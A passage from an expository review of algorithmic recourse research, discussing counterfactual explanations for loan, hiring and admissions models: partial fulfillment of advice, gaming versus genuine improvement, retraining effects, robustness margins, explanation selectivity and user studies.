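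The average size of the changes recommended by the exact search rose only from 0.057 to 0.077. This probably understates the burden, because the average covers only valid recommendations and likely excludes the people who would have needed the largest changes.

The success rate fell much less when applicants were asked only to rank the features. The exact search still succeeded for 95.9 per cent of them, but 39 to 49 per cent received advice that involved the feature they had ranked hardest to change. That advice is useless to anyone who gave a feature that rank because she could not change it at all, so a lender should ask separately which features an applicant cannot change.

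Personal constraints can also create unfairness that an ordinary comparison of costs would miss. Budde and colleagues assigned race at random, so it had no effect on finances or the lender's decisions. They then made members of one group more likely to be able to change income and savings, and the others more likely to be able to change the loan's amount and duration. Cost and plausibility differed between the groups, and non-white women fared worst. Because the researchers invented these constraints, the result shows that such a gap can arise, but not how large it is among real borrowers.

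### Following advice in part

All these methods assume that the person carries out the whole recommendation. She may instead pay off two of four credit cards, or get an $800 raise when the lender recommended $1,000, and apply again hoping that is enough. Zhou (2023), in *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations*, studied what happens when an applicant repeatedly carries out only part of the recommendation and receives a new one after each refusal.

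The applicant's total effort falls if the original advice asked for more than necessary. If it asked for a $1,000 raise and $800 is enough, she doesn't need the last $200. Otherwise, the outcome depends on whether the lender keeps giving her the same target.

Zhou proved that it does if the method always finds the sufficient change that takes the least total effort, summed across features. A step towards the target reduces the effort still needed to reach it by the full effort of the step. The step cannot bring any other target closer by more than that, so the original target still takes the least effort. Her total effort is then at most what she would have needed to follow the advice in full the first time. The same holds for a method that picks the closest case from a fixed list of approved people.

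Gradient search has no such guarantee. In Zhou's example, a mortgage lender would approve an applicant with savings of $10,000 and a debt of $1,000, or with savings of $40,000 and a debt of $4,000. For an applicant with savings of $20,000 and a debt of $2,000, the search recommends the higher pair. She gets halfway, to $30,000 and $3,000, and applies again. This time the search happens to find the lower pair, and going halfway towards it returns her to where she started, so she could repeat this forever without getting the mortgage.

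Random search can waste an applicant's effort too. Suppose she starts midway between two targets, goes half the remaining distance before each new recommendation, and is more likely to be given the closer target. In Zhou's version of this case, there is a 42 per cent chance that at least one new recommendation sends her back the other way. With five targets arranged around her, she needs on average about ten times the effort of following the first recommendation in full.

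The effects were smaller with real data. Zhou simulated applicants who used the DiCE software with a random forest and could apply up to 30 times. On census data, going 30 or 50 per cent of the way each time raised the total effort by up to 80 per cent in some settings, mainly when applicants chose at random among 20 counterfactuals. On German credit data, smaller steps reduced the total effort for two of the three search methods, because the original advice went well past the threshold. The measure counts only changes to features, not the time and trouble of applying again.

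A lender could prevent the back-and-forth by recording its first recommendation and repeating it until the applicant meets it. This would work with any search method, for as long as the lender kept the same model.

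## Changing the prediction or improving the outcome

An applicant may follow a recommendation fully and change the model's prediction without changing the outcome it predicts. This happens, for example, when she changes a feature that is an effect of the outcome, because changing an effect does not change its cause.

Suppose an employer scores applicants for programming jobs on two features: training (X₁) and activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code (X₂). Training adds to a person's skill, Y, and skilled people are more active:

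Y := X₁ + U_Y

X₂ := Y + U₂

Training and the background factors U_Y and U₂ are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Training and activity differ from skill by errors of the same typical size, so the best prediction of skill is their average, (X₁ + X₂) / 2. The employer interviews anyone whose prediction is at least 1.

One applicant has a value of 0 for everything, including both background factors. She could reach the threshold in two ways.

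| Action | Training | Activity | Skill | Prediction | Prediction after a refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise activity to 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Raise training to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An applicant who raises only her activity is gaming the model, and this may take very little work. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar hiring example and mentions tools that automatically post daily contributions to GitHub. Training counts as improvement because it raises the applicant's skill, which in turn raises her activity.

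The last column assumes that everyone sets their activity at will and that the employer then refits the model on newer data. Activity no longer carries any information about skill, so the new model uses only training and refuses the applicant who raised her activity. She would be refused even with much less gaming. If one applicant in ten sets activity at random, with the same mean and spread as before, the best linear refit has weights of about 0.63 for training and 0.41 for activity. The applicant with an activity of 2 now scores 0.82 and fails, while the one who trained scores 1.04.

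### Meaningful and effective recourse

König and colleagues proposed *meaningful recourse*, which requires the recommended action to bring both the prediction and the target, Y, to the threshold. Training meets this requirement, but raising activity does not. To check whether an action meets it, the employer needs the full equations, including the one for skill, to compute the structural counterfactual for Y.

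*Effective recourse* requires only that the person act on causes of the target. The employer can apply this rule if it knows which features are causes, even without the equation for skill. The rule excludes no useful advice, because changing something that does not cause skill cannot improve skill. However, acting on a cause may raise the prediction more than it raises the target.

König and colleagues proved that effective recourse is also meaningful under three conditions. The model must predict the target perfectly on the existing data. The relation between the model's features and the target must stay the same when people act on the causes. This holds if the data include every direct cause of the target, every direct effect, and every other direct cause of those effects. Finally, the person must end up with a combination of features that can occur in the existing data, since the model's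 predictions may be wrong for other combinations.

Models rarely predict perfectly, and the hiring model does not. The stability condition can also fail when a cause is missing from the data, such as the carefulness that leads some people to take a driving course. A careless driver who takes the course on her insurer's advice will then improve less than the model predicts.

### Improvement with a stated probability

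König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, replaced the demand for certain improvement with a probability. For a target that is either favourable (1) or unfavourable (0), their method finds the action a that solves

min cost(a; x), subject to P(Y′ = 1 | do(a), x) ≥ γ

Here x is the person's present features, Y′ is her outcome after the action, and γ is the required probability of improvement. If the employer knows the structural equations, it can calculate her individual probability of improvement. If it knows only the causal graph, it can use the average effect on similar people, as ordinary causal recourse does.

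The constraint does not depend on the model's decision. König and colleagues argue that a second constraint, requiring acceptance by the model, would be either redundant or unfair, because it would rule out actions that help people whenever the model failed to detect the improvement. In that case, they would rather fix the model.

For the version based on similar people, no fix is necessary. Actions on causes leave the relation between features and target intact, so an optimal model's average prediction for those people equals their probability of improvement, γ. This gives a guarantee of acceptance. If the model accepts a share η of them, its predictions are at most 1 for that share and at most the threshold t for the rest. The average therefore satisfies γ ≤ η + (1 − η)t, which rearranges to

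η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With a threshold of 0.5, a 95 per cent chance of improvement guarantees at least a 90 per cent chance of acceptance, but a 75 per cent chance guarantees only 50 per cent.

The individual version needs more than the person's new features, because her old ones can contain information that the new ones lack. Suppose X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, and at each step the value goes up by 1 or stays the same, with X₂ capped at 2. If a person has X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 2, the value must have gone up at both steps, so Y will be 2 if she raises X₁ to 1. But her new features, X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2, are also compatible with Y = 1. König and colleagues propose a second model for returning applicants, which uses the old features and the action as well as the new features.

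A hospital that admits visitors who seem free of Covid illustrates how ordinary recourse can change a prediction without improving the outcome. Half of the visitors are vaccinated, which usually prevents infection, and infection usually causes symptoms. The model admits everyone without symptoms. Ordinary causal recourse recommends cough drops because they are the easiest way to get admitted, although they don't treat the infection. Among the people who follow this advice, the model's accuracy falls from about 95 per cent to about 5 per cent. If the hospital then refits the model on equal numbers of old and new records, it admits only the advice-takers who were already vaccinated, about 13 per cent of the group by the example's equations.

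The researchers compared the methods on simulated data, for which they knew the true equations. The table gives results for two of the four data sets. It shows the individual versions of the two causal methods, with a 95 per cent requirement. "Other models" are refits on data from before anyone acted, with about the same accuracy as the original.

| Data and method | Improved | Accepted | Accepted by other models | Average cost |
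|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming skill, nearest counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.3 |
| Programming skill, causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.1 |
| Programming skill, ICR | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.2 |
| Covid, nearest counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.6 |
| Covid, causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.5 |
| Covid, ICR | 95% | 95% | 95% | 2.0 |

The improvement-focused advice worked as intended but required much more effort. On the programming data, it took about a hundred times as much effort as causal recourse, although the researchers set the effort values themselves and treated extra GitHub contributions as almost effortless.

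Acting on causes was not enough to ensure improvement. In another data set, every feature was a cause of the target, so gaming was impossible. Causal recourse still improved the outcome for only 49 per cent of people, because it aimed just past a threshold of 0.5, while ICR improved it for 95 per cent.

König and colleagues conclude that other models are unlikely to accept people who follow advice that ignores the target. Their figures do not support so strong a claim, since the other models accepted at least 60 per cent of these people, and nearly everyone in the Covid data. But those models were refitted on old data, in which nobody had taken cough drops, so the figures cannot show what happens once the advice has changed the data.

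### Advice that changes the data

König, Fokkema and colleagues studied that change. They call a recourse method *performatively valid* for a group of people if the best refitted model still accepts every combination of features in the group that the original model accepted. This must hold whatever share of the new training data comes from people who followed the advice.

A method is valid in this sense if, once a person's new features are known, the action she took gives no further information about her outcome. Gaming fails this test because the action does give further information. If two programmers are equally active on GitHub but one used an automatic tool, knowing which one used it helps predict who is more skilled. The refitted model cannot distinguish them, so it gives activity less weight for both.

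König, Fokkema and colleagues proved that, without hidden common causes, advice can invalidate itself in only two ways. People may be advised to change an effect of the target, as in the GitHub case. Or an effect of the target may influence who receives advice and what they are advised to do, which can invalidate the advice even when everyone changes a cause of the target.

In their example of the second problem, half of all applicants have a degree. An unobserved trait, autonomy, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy exceeds 0.45, and people without one if it exceeds 0.55. Everyone is active on GitHub except unqualified people without a degree. The model rejects only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, all of whom have an autonomy of 0.55 or less.

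If these people earn degrees, only the 18 per cent with an autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified, whereas 55 per cent of the original degree holders are qualified. If a fifth of the new training data comes from people who followed the advice, only 43 per cent of the degree holders in it are qualified. Because the two groups have identical features, the refitted model then refuses everyone with a degree, including people who never needed advice.

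An employer who knew the equations could have predicted that a degree would qualify so few of the refused applicants, but one who knew only the causal graph would have estimated 55 per cent.

Either of two assumptions rules out this problem for advice that avoids changing the target's effects. The first is that the background factors behind the target and its effects take fresh values before the next decision, so the earlier features give no information about the new values. The second is that these factors stay the same and the features reveal their combined influence equally well before and after the action. The opening example satisfies the second assumption. Activity minus training equals U_Y + U₂, and raising training leaves this difference unchanged, so knowing that somebody trained on advice adds no information.

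The researchers tested the theory on five kinds of simulated data and on a model of college grades fitted to real records. When they refitted the models on data in which a third came from people who had acted, the acceptance rate in the college setting fell by nearly 80 per cent for both nearest counterfactuals and causal recourse. For ICR it did not fall in any setting, including some where neither assumption held. The researchers had deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the results show how large the fall can be, not how large it usually is.

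### Repeated retraining

A refit changes what people have a reason to do, which changes the data again. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, ask whether this process settles down. In their framework, a lender uses a linear score with weights w and recommends the action that best balances a higher score against its cost. With quadratic costs, that action is

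a = (κ/2) C⁻¹ G w

C contains the costs of changing each feature, G describes how a change in one feature affects the others, and κ measures how strongly people respond. A model is *stable* if retraining it on the data that results from its use returns the same model.

A case with one feature shows why this can fail. Suppose the feature has mean 0 and variance 1 and equals the target at first. The lender starts with a weight of 1. Everyone games the feature, raising it by A times the weight w without changing the target. The best new weight is then 1 / (1 + A²w²). If A is 1, successive refits move the weight from 1 to 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and it settles near 0.68. If A is 3, they move it from 1 to 0.1, 0.92, 0.12 and 0.89, and it keeps alternating between high and low values. When the weight is high, people game the feature, so the lender lowers the weight. People then game the feature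 less, which makes it informative again.

Avasarala and colleagues proved that, given enough data, repeated retraining converges to a stable model if κ < m / (βΛ). Here m measures how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how quickly its slope can change. Λ is larger when features are easier to change, or when changing them has larger effects on other features and on the target. Under similar conditions, the distance between the stable model and the model with the lowest possible error after people respond is at most proportional to κΛ/m.

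On simulated loan data with seven features, full retraining converged quickly for small values of κ but not for values of 5, 10 or 15. On Taiwanese credit card records, it converged for every value tested. With constants estimated from the data, the theorem guarantees convergence only for κ below about 0.00000001, so it is of little use in practice. Models that allowed for people's responses had lower error than a model that ignored them, and the advantage grew with κ. But these responses were simulated with fitted equations rather than observed in real borrowers.

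Stability does not imply improvement either. In the case with one feature, the lender's weight settles near 0.68 and everyone goes on gaming.

### Retraining for other reasons

Lenders also retrain their models because the economy changes, because they expand into a new region or because they find mistakes in their records. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, tested all three kinds of update and found that each could invalidate advice from leading methods. They also proved a trade-off between the probability of invalidation and the size of the change a person is advised to make. The smallest sufficient change brings her only just to the decision boundary, so if the boundary shifts slightly, she can still be rejected.

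Robust methods add a margin of safety to the recommended change. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) introduced the first of these methods, ROAR, which looks for changes that would still work after a plausible shift in the model. The loan applicant needs a balance of $30,000 as long as the model gives each dollar in the bank a weight of 5. If a refit might reduce that weight to 4.5, she would need $33,333. The margin raises the amount she must save from $5,000 to $8,333, and if the weight stays at 5, she did not need to save the extra $3,333.

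The added cost of robust recourse in practice is less certain than its effectiveness. *RecourseBench* (2026) reproduced 36 of 72 published ROAR measurements to within 15 per cent. Validity generally matched the published results, but cost often did not.

*Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) identifies a further drawback of recommendations that must satisfy many possible models. Such recommendations have to lead to a region where favourable outcomes clearly outnumber unfavourable ones in the data, and these regions tend to reflect how the majority behaves. People in smaller groups therefore lose options that would have suited them, and differences between groups grow. The paper supports this with a theoretical argument and experiments on 39 data sets.

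Ganesh and colleagues also question which future models the advice should have to remain valid under. Some methods, including ROAR, consider every model whose weights are close to the current model's. These can include inaccurate models that no lender would adopt, so the required margin can be too large. Ganesh and colleagues consider only models about as accurate as the best one.

There are usually many such models. Ganesh and colleagues propose that the lender choose one that accepts more of the applicants who followed its earlier advice, so that applicants do not bear the whole burden. Suppose each of three equally accurate models would accept a returning applicant with an independent probability of 70 per cent. The chance that at least one of them accepts her is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97 per cent. The gain across all applicants is smaller, because the lender must use one model for everyone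 and different people may need different ones.

Neither a margin nor a choice of model deals with gaming. In the hiring example, an applicant could raise her activity to 3 or 4 to be safe, but if every applicant sets activity at will, the refitted model gives it no weight.

### Errors, limited places and mistaken causes

*The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) showed that recourse can make a lender's decisions less accurate even when people really improve. Suppose 100 refused applicants each have a 10 per cent chance of repaying. Refusing them all is a mistake in about 10 cases. If they all make the smallest change that gets them accepted, and the change really improves their chance of repaying, they end up at the decision boundary, where that chance is 50 per cent. The lender then accepts them all and is wrong in about 50 cases.

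Fokkema and colleagues proved that the error rate rises whenever the original classifier is as accurate as possible and at least some refused people move to its boundary. In an example with two overlapping bell-shaped groups, the error rate rises from about 12 to 31 per cent if everyone who receives advice improves, and to 50 per cent if everyone games the classifier.

Results on real data were more mixed. With the method of Wachter and colleagues on census records, the estimated error rose from 21 to 30 per cent for a logistic regression but fell from 15 to 5 per cent for a model built from many decision trees. The researchers had to estimate the outcomes with another model because nobody had made the recommended changes. In their view, the theorem did not apply to the exceptions because those classifiers were not accurate enough about the people who were refused.

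Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse in its current form is not reliably beneficial. But the error rate is an incomplete measure of benefit, because it leaves out the additional 40 of the 100 applicants who would now repay. The 50 defaults matter to the borrowers as well as the lender, but they result from applicants stopping at the decision boundary. If the advice had required a 95 per cent chance of repayment, and applicants had achieved it, the lender would be wrong about only 5 of them, though each would have had to do more to get the loan.

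A lender that expects people to follow its advice can also raise its threshold in advance. Suppose every refused applicant within a certain distance of the threshold will make the changes needed to reach it. If the lender raises the threshold by that distance, it approves exactly the same people as it would have without recourse. Their effort is wasted if it changes only the prediction. If it also makes them more likely to repay, the lender gets safer borrowers, but some of them have to work for a loan they would otherwise have received at once.

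Helping applicants improve does not increase the number of places, as König and colleagues acknowledged in their paper on meaningful recourse. If a university has 20 places for 100 applicants and 30 of those refused later reach the old cut-off, 50 people now qualify and at least 30 of them must miss out. The cut-off rises even though the scoring model stays the same. A safety margin makes this worse because everyone aims higher, which raises the cut-off further.

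Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, tries to anticipate the new cut-off. The method decides which refused applicants should receive advice and what score they should aim for, balancing the average effort required of them against the share who will get in. In experiments on four real and two synthetic data sets, this led to more acceptances than advice based on the old cut-off. Individual targets achieved the highest acceptance rates but required more effort, while a single target for everyone often gave a better balance between effort and acceptance when the university was content with a lower rate. However, some people who could have reached the old cut-off get no advice. Jabbari also assumes that everyone who receives advice follows it, so the university will overestimate the competition if some do not.

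The lender may also be mistaken about causes, since the true causal model is rarely known. König and colleagues add that a target such as suitability for a job can be too vague to have clear causes. They assumed correct causal knowledge in their experiments. An employer who wrongly believed that GitHub activity builds skill could recommend more of it as improvement, when it would only raise the applicant's predicted suitability.

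Such a mistake is worse than an ordinary scoring error because the applicant may spend years acting on it. An employer can reduce the risk by checking what happened to people who followed its advice. Plečko and colleagues provide a statistical test for one assumption of this kind, about how closely a person's results before and after acting are related. They also provide another method for cases where the test rejects that assumption. Both need records of the same people before and after they acted, so they cannot protect the first applicants.

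### Honouring old advice

Wachter and colleagues suggested the simpler remedy of guaranteeing the result of a counterfactual for a fixed period. The lender could retrain as often as it liked, but anyone who met the stated conditions before the deadline would get the loan. This protects the applicant from every kind of refit without requiring her to save an extra $3,333. It also moves the risk of a mistaken causal model to the lender, which chose the model and gave the advice.

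König and colleagues agree that people can plan only if advice either stays valid indefinitely or has a clear expiry date. But they object to guaranteeing advice that does not improve the target, which they call "a binding commitment to misclassification". If the hospital had promised to admit anyone whose symptoms disappeared, it would have to let in people who had taken cough drops and were probably still infectious.

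The objection supports restricting guarantees to advice that is likely to improve the target, but it is a weak reason to refuse them altogether, because the employer loses little by giving a guarantee when the improvement is real. In the opening example, the refitted model accepts the applicant who trained, so the employer would lose nothing by keeping its promise to her. The promise matters when the employer has misjudged the causes or conditions have changed. In those cases, it seems fairer for the employer to bear the loss than for an applicant who did what the employer asked.

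The length of the guarantee should depend on the action. Six months may be enough to pay off a credit card, but a degree takes years, during which the lender's circumstances may change a great deal. A guarantee that long could be expensive for the lender, but a shorter one would be useless to the student. A university with limited places would also have to reserve some for returning applicants, and it could not safely guarantee more places than it had.

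## How much to tell: completeness and selectivity

A lender that honours its old advice must still decide how much that advice should include. As Barocas and colleagues note, a borrower who is told only that she needs a higher income may take a better-paid job, not knowing that the model also counts length of employment. The lender may then refuse her again because she is new to the job, even though what it told her was true.

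*Completeness* is how much of a model's relevant behaviour an explanation reveals. Relevance depends on the question, and an explanation is complete for a question if the answer is the same for every model that fits the explanation. "She would have got the loan with $30,000 in the bank" fits the lender in the loan case, which adds her salary to five times her balance. It also fits a lender that ignores salary and approves anyone with $30,000. So from the explanation we can tell that $30,000 would have been enough, but not whether salary counts.

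*Selectivity* means giving only some of the true counterfactuals, chosen to suit the recipient or the purpose. König and colleagues describe audit explanations as more complete and recourse recommendations as more selective, and they consider selectivity essential to good advice.

### True statements that mislead

A single query to the model can show that a counterfactual is false, but not that it is incomplete. An incomplete counterfactual misleads because the reader draws wrong conclusions from what the lender left out, usually that the omitted features do not matter or that there is no other way to get the loan.

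Barocas and colleagues give two more cases. In the first, a careful borrower wants a loan only at a low interest rate, but the lender tells her how to qualify for one at a high rate. She may conclude that no other rate is on offer, although a different change would have got her the cheaper loan. In the second, a model favours people who have spent two to four years in their job but not those who have stayed for five or more. An applicant told only that two years would have been enough may wait five to be safe, and be rejected again. The nearest counterfactual by L1 distance has the same weakness in an audit, because it can leave a feature unchanged even though the model uses it.

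The full set of counterfactuals for a refused applicant contains every input that the model would approve, and its edge is the decision boundary. In the loan case, the lender could disclose the whole set in one line, because the rule is a sum and a threshold, but for a large neural network the list would be too long for anyone to read.

Narrow questions can also require many counterfactuals. Huang and Grote imagine a rejected job applicant for whom "if you were white, you would have been offered an interview" is false, and so is "if you were a man", but "if you were a white man" is true. This happens, for instance, if she is two points short and the model adds one point for being white and one for being a man. Checking the features separately would miss the discrimination. With k suspect features that each have one alternative value, there are 2ᵏ − 1 combinations of changes to test, which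 is 1,023 for ten features. If each of the ten has three alternative values, there are 4¹⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575.

These numbers are a problem for a reader, but less so for a computer, which can run most models on 1,023 inputs quickly. The auditor can also use a shortcut if each suspect change can only raise the model's score. She changes all ten features at once, and if the model still refuses the applicant, no smaller combination would have helped. If the model approves the applicant, the auditor undoes the changes one by one, restoring any whose removal leads to a refusal. Eleven queries are then enough to find a combination in which every change is needed. In other models, the shortcut can miss a case because one change may cancel another.

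### The case for choosing a few

The usual argument for selectivity comes from research on how people explain things to one another, which the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed in 2019. He argued that people's explanations are contrastive, meaning they address why one thing happened rather than another, and that people expect one or two causes selected from many. A counterfactual explanation fits this description well because it contrasts a refusal with an approval and usually names only a few features.

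Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, summarise psychological research on how people imagine alternatives to what happened. People tend to change events that were recent, exceptional or under somebody's control, and they do this more after a bad outcome. One theory holds that imagining these alternatives helps people form intentions for the future. If so, the way people choose what to change suits recourse better than audit. A person's race is neither recent nor under her control, so an explanation that selects changes in the same way is likely to leave it out.

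People explain things selectively, but it does not follow that a particular selection helps them. Researchers have proposed hundreds of methods for generating counterfactuals but have tested few of them on users.

Kuhl and colleagues compared two selection rules in an online game. Players fed a pack of aliens by choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants, without knowing which plants were nutritious. The game had twelve rounds, and after every second round players saw a choice that would have made the pack grow more. One group saw the closest such choice, while the other group's examples had to come from the model's training data, a common way to make counterfactuals plausible.

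The closest examples worked better than the plausible ones among the 74 players whose data the researchers kept, although the researchers had expected the opposite. In the last round, the "closest" group's packs were larger by 1.10 standard deviations, a large effect, but the difference across all rounds was not significant. The two groups rated the explanations similarly and did about equally well at naming the plants that mattered, though only the "plausible" group clearly beat guessing. Close examples seem to have helped people act without helping them describe the rule. People have no expectations about what aliens eat, so plausibility may matter more in a familiar setting such as lending.

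Closeness is only a rough guide to what people want. In a pilot with 20 online workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that the counterfactual people preferred matched the one proximity would select in only 64 per cent of cases. *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) reports that distance did not affect people's willingness to accept a recommendation. People were most likely to act on a recommendation when the distance was minimal, but beyond that, greater distance made no difference.

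### One point, several points or a range

Showing several counterfactuals reveals more of the model than showing one. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) cite a loan experiment by Bove and colleagues in which people who saw several counterfactuals reported understanding the system better and also did better on a test. VanNostrand's team went further and gave people ranges of values. Instead of an applicant income of $854, they might give a range of $412 to $1,013. The model is guaranteed to approve every combination of values within the ranges.

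They randomly assigned 252 people to see points or ranges, presented as numbers, sentences or diagrams. Participants then answered twelve questions about mock loan refusals, such as which change would probably win approval and whether the model would accept a new application. In the table, partial η² is the share of the variation in scores that the type of explanation accounts for, excluding variation due to the experiment's other factors.

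| Measure | Ranges | Single points | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 12 | 9.24 | 5.46 | 0.47 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 25 | 18.33 | 13.49 | 0.20 |
| Predictions made with confidence, out of 4 | 2.17 | 1.31 | 0.15 |

People who saw ranges were also more satisfied (0.16) and slightly more trusting (0.06). The form of presentation did not significantly affect understanding. Of the 125 people who saw single points, 45 said they had judged new applications by how close the applications were to the point. This is often a mistake, because an input very near an approved one can still be rejected.

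These are very large effects, but the test favoured explanations that gave ranges. Participants could see the explanation while they answered, and the researchers built the answer options by adjusting applications that matched it. A person with a range could therefore often find the answer by checking whether a number fell inside it. That skill is useful to someone about to reapply, but it is not the same as knowing how the model treats other applicants.

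In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of a model. Each participant saw the model's prediction with a range, a single counterfactual, a list of feature importances or no explanation. Only the range group's estimates were significantly closer to the true prices than those of the group without explanations (coefficient −0.164). The coefficient for the single-counterfactual group was −0.123 (p = 0.079), and the differences between the kinds of explanation were not significant. When participants had to predict the model's output for new houses without help, no group did better than any other.

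Ranges did not significantly beat points, so Röber and colleagues go too far in concluding that their results "firmly establish the superiority" of ranges. The null result on new houses is probably more important for audit, since it suggests that people do not learn how the model behaves by reading a series of explanations. The range group also chose to rely on the model more often when they could see all the features of a house. This was sensible because the model was usually more accurate than they were, but relying on a bad model as readily would be harmful.

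### Choosing what to do

Explanations for recourse should help people choose well. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) had participants play career counsellors to students who had failed to get an internship. A hidden formula scored four skills, and participants could recommend up to four courses, each of which improved one skill. They saw either the nearest counterfactual or "reason codes", a ranked list of the three skills that counted most. They had to get the student accepted as soon as possible because she was about to lose her home, which the formula did not take into account.

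Among the 100 participants in the main analysis, acceptance rates were almost the same, at 78.5 per cent with counterfactuals and 77.2 per cent with reason codes, but successful plans differed in how long they took. In some tasks, the courses in the counterfactual took three semesters although another combination took two. In those tasks, successful plans took an average of 2.90 semesters with counterfactuals and 2.47 with reason codes, a large effect (r = 0.61). When the timetable suited the counterfactual, successful plans took slightly less time with counterfactuals (2.00 semesters) than with reason codes (2.08).

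Most people followed the counterfactual. Those with reason codes knew less about what would be enough but more about which skills counted, so they could look for a faster route. The researchers designed the timetables to conflict with the counterfactual's advice, and only one of the seven sufficient combinations could be finished in two semesters. The experiment therefore shows that a single counterfactual can lead people to a worse plan, but not how often this happens. In a further experiment with 102 people, two counterfactuals led to more acceptances than reason codes, but still to slower plans when the timetable conflicted with the advice.

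Even so, 74 per cent of participants in the main experiment preferred counterfactuals. A lender that chose its explanations by customer satisfaction would therefore have picked the format that served people worse whenever they had constraints the lender did not know about.

### When the lender does the choosing

Barocas and colleagues think such constraints are normal. One of the hidden assumptions they list is that a feature matters only to the decision at hand. An applicant may be planning to change jobs for better health insurance, and if she followed advice to keep her current job, she would miss out on that insurance. Another may prefer to raise her income, even if paying off debt is easier, because a higher income would also improve other parts of her life.

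The lender could select explanations better if it knew about her health, family and plans. But it would have to collect this information, perhaps from social media, and Barocas and colleagues regard privacy as part of the autonomy that explanations are meant to protect. They acknowledge that people sometimes gain by giving up information and control, as when they hire a lawyer. But a lender, unlike a lawyer, has no legal duty to act in the client's interest.

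Without such a duty, the need to select gives the lender a new kind of power. It can decide which interest rate the counterfactual is for, and may pick the most profitable one. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* considers a more direct motive, selling explanations as advertising space. For example, a college might pay lenders to recommend a degree, even to applicants who could qualify for the loan by closing a credit card. According to the paper, such income could encourage companies to offer explanations at all, but could also conflict with the reasons for requiring them.

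Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call the selection of convenient explanations "explanation hacking". The name recalls p-hacking, in which a researcher analyses the same data in many ways and publishes only the analysis with a significant result. A single decision can have thousands of true counterfactuals, so a company can nearly always find a true one that suits it. The experiments on cherry-picking showed that outsiders can rarely detect this selection from the explanations alone.

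The comparison with p-hacking is a good one, except that a p-hacked result is often false, whereas a hacked counterfactual is true and may even be good advice. The bank's advice to the 65-year-old would have worked, but it hid the main reason for her refusal. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would want the bank to explain that reason first. Huang and Grote reply that explaining the main reason may not be enough. If a different race would have changed the decision, the applicant has grounds to object, even if race was not the main reason.

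### Remedies and their costs

Somebody has to select, so the remedies either limit the company's discretion or pass it to someone else.

| Remedy | Effort | Privacy | Trade secrecy | Exposure to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diverse set | The person must compare several options | Low, unless the examples are real customers' records | Rises with the size of the set | Moderate, since people learn more routes to approval |
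| A selection rule fixed in advance | Falls mainly on the company | Low | Low, since the company discloses the method rather than the model | Depends on the features the rule covers |
| Questions chosen by the person | High, because she must know what to ask | Answers may reveal data about others | High without a limit on questions | High without a limit on questions |
| Audit access for experts | High for the company and the auditor | Auditors may see personal records | Low if auditors keep the model confidential | Low until the findings become public |

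The user studies mostly support giving several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues proposed. A diverse set also lets the person use what she knows about her own life without having to disclose it. But the lender still chooses how many counterfactuals to give and what counts as diverse. Two lenders following the same principle could give different sets because, as Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou note, different methods can yield different explanations.

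The privacy risk depends on the method. Plausible counterfactuals like those in the alien game come directly from the training data. A lender that used this method would reveal one customer's details to another. It could avoid this by giving ranges instead.

Barocas and colleagues would require companies, at an absolute minimum, to disclose how they generate explanations. This is a small burden, and it stops a company from changing the method to suit each case. But a company could still choose a rule at the outset, such as "report the change that involves the fewest features", because of what that rule hides.

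A better rule would require the lender to test every combination of a listed set of suspect features for every refused applicant, and to report any that would have changed the decision. If there were none, the lender could say so in one sentence: "No change to your age, sex or marital status, alone or together, would have changed this decision." That sentence covers many counterfactuals and is complete for the question it answers. The applicant cannot verify it herself, so an auditor would have to check a sample. The test would also miss proxies such as postcodes unless the list included them.

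Barocas and colleagues suggest a different kind of constraint, a fiduciary duty like a lawyer's, to choose explanations in the applicant's interest. This suits advice, where nobody can specify in advance what will help each person. It suits audit less well, because a lender acting in good faith could still leave out the counterfactual about age on the grounds that applicants cannot change their age.

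An applicant who can enter her own changes and see the results does not depend on the changes the lender selects. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) describes GAM Coach, an interface in which people change feature values themselves and develop a plan step by step. According to Upadhyay and colleagues, users found GAM Coach helpful and preferred their own plans to the default ones, but it works only with linear models or linear approximations and assumes that the features are independent.

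Huang and Grote favour a similar arrangement for people who want to challenge a decision, with a limited number of questions. The limit is necessary because enough answers can let someone reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information, but it also makes it difficult to choose what to ask. An applicant with ten questions could test the explanations she finds most likely, or spread the questions over her finances, history and demographic features. Ten questions would cover less than 1 per cent of the 1,023 combinations in the earlier example. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with a headache, who knows everything about her own habits but not which of them matter. A trained adviser could help, but would add to the expense.

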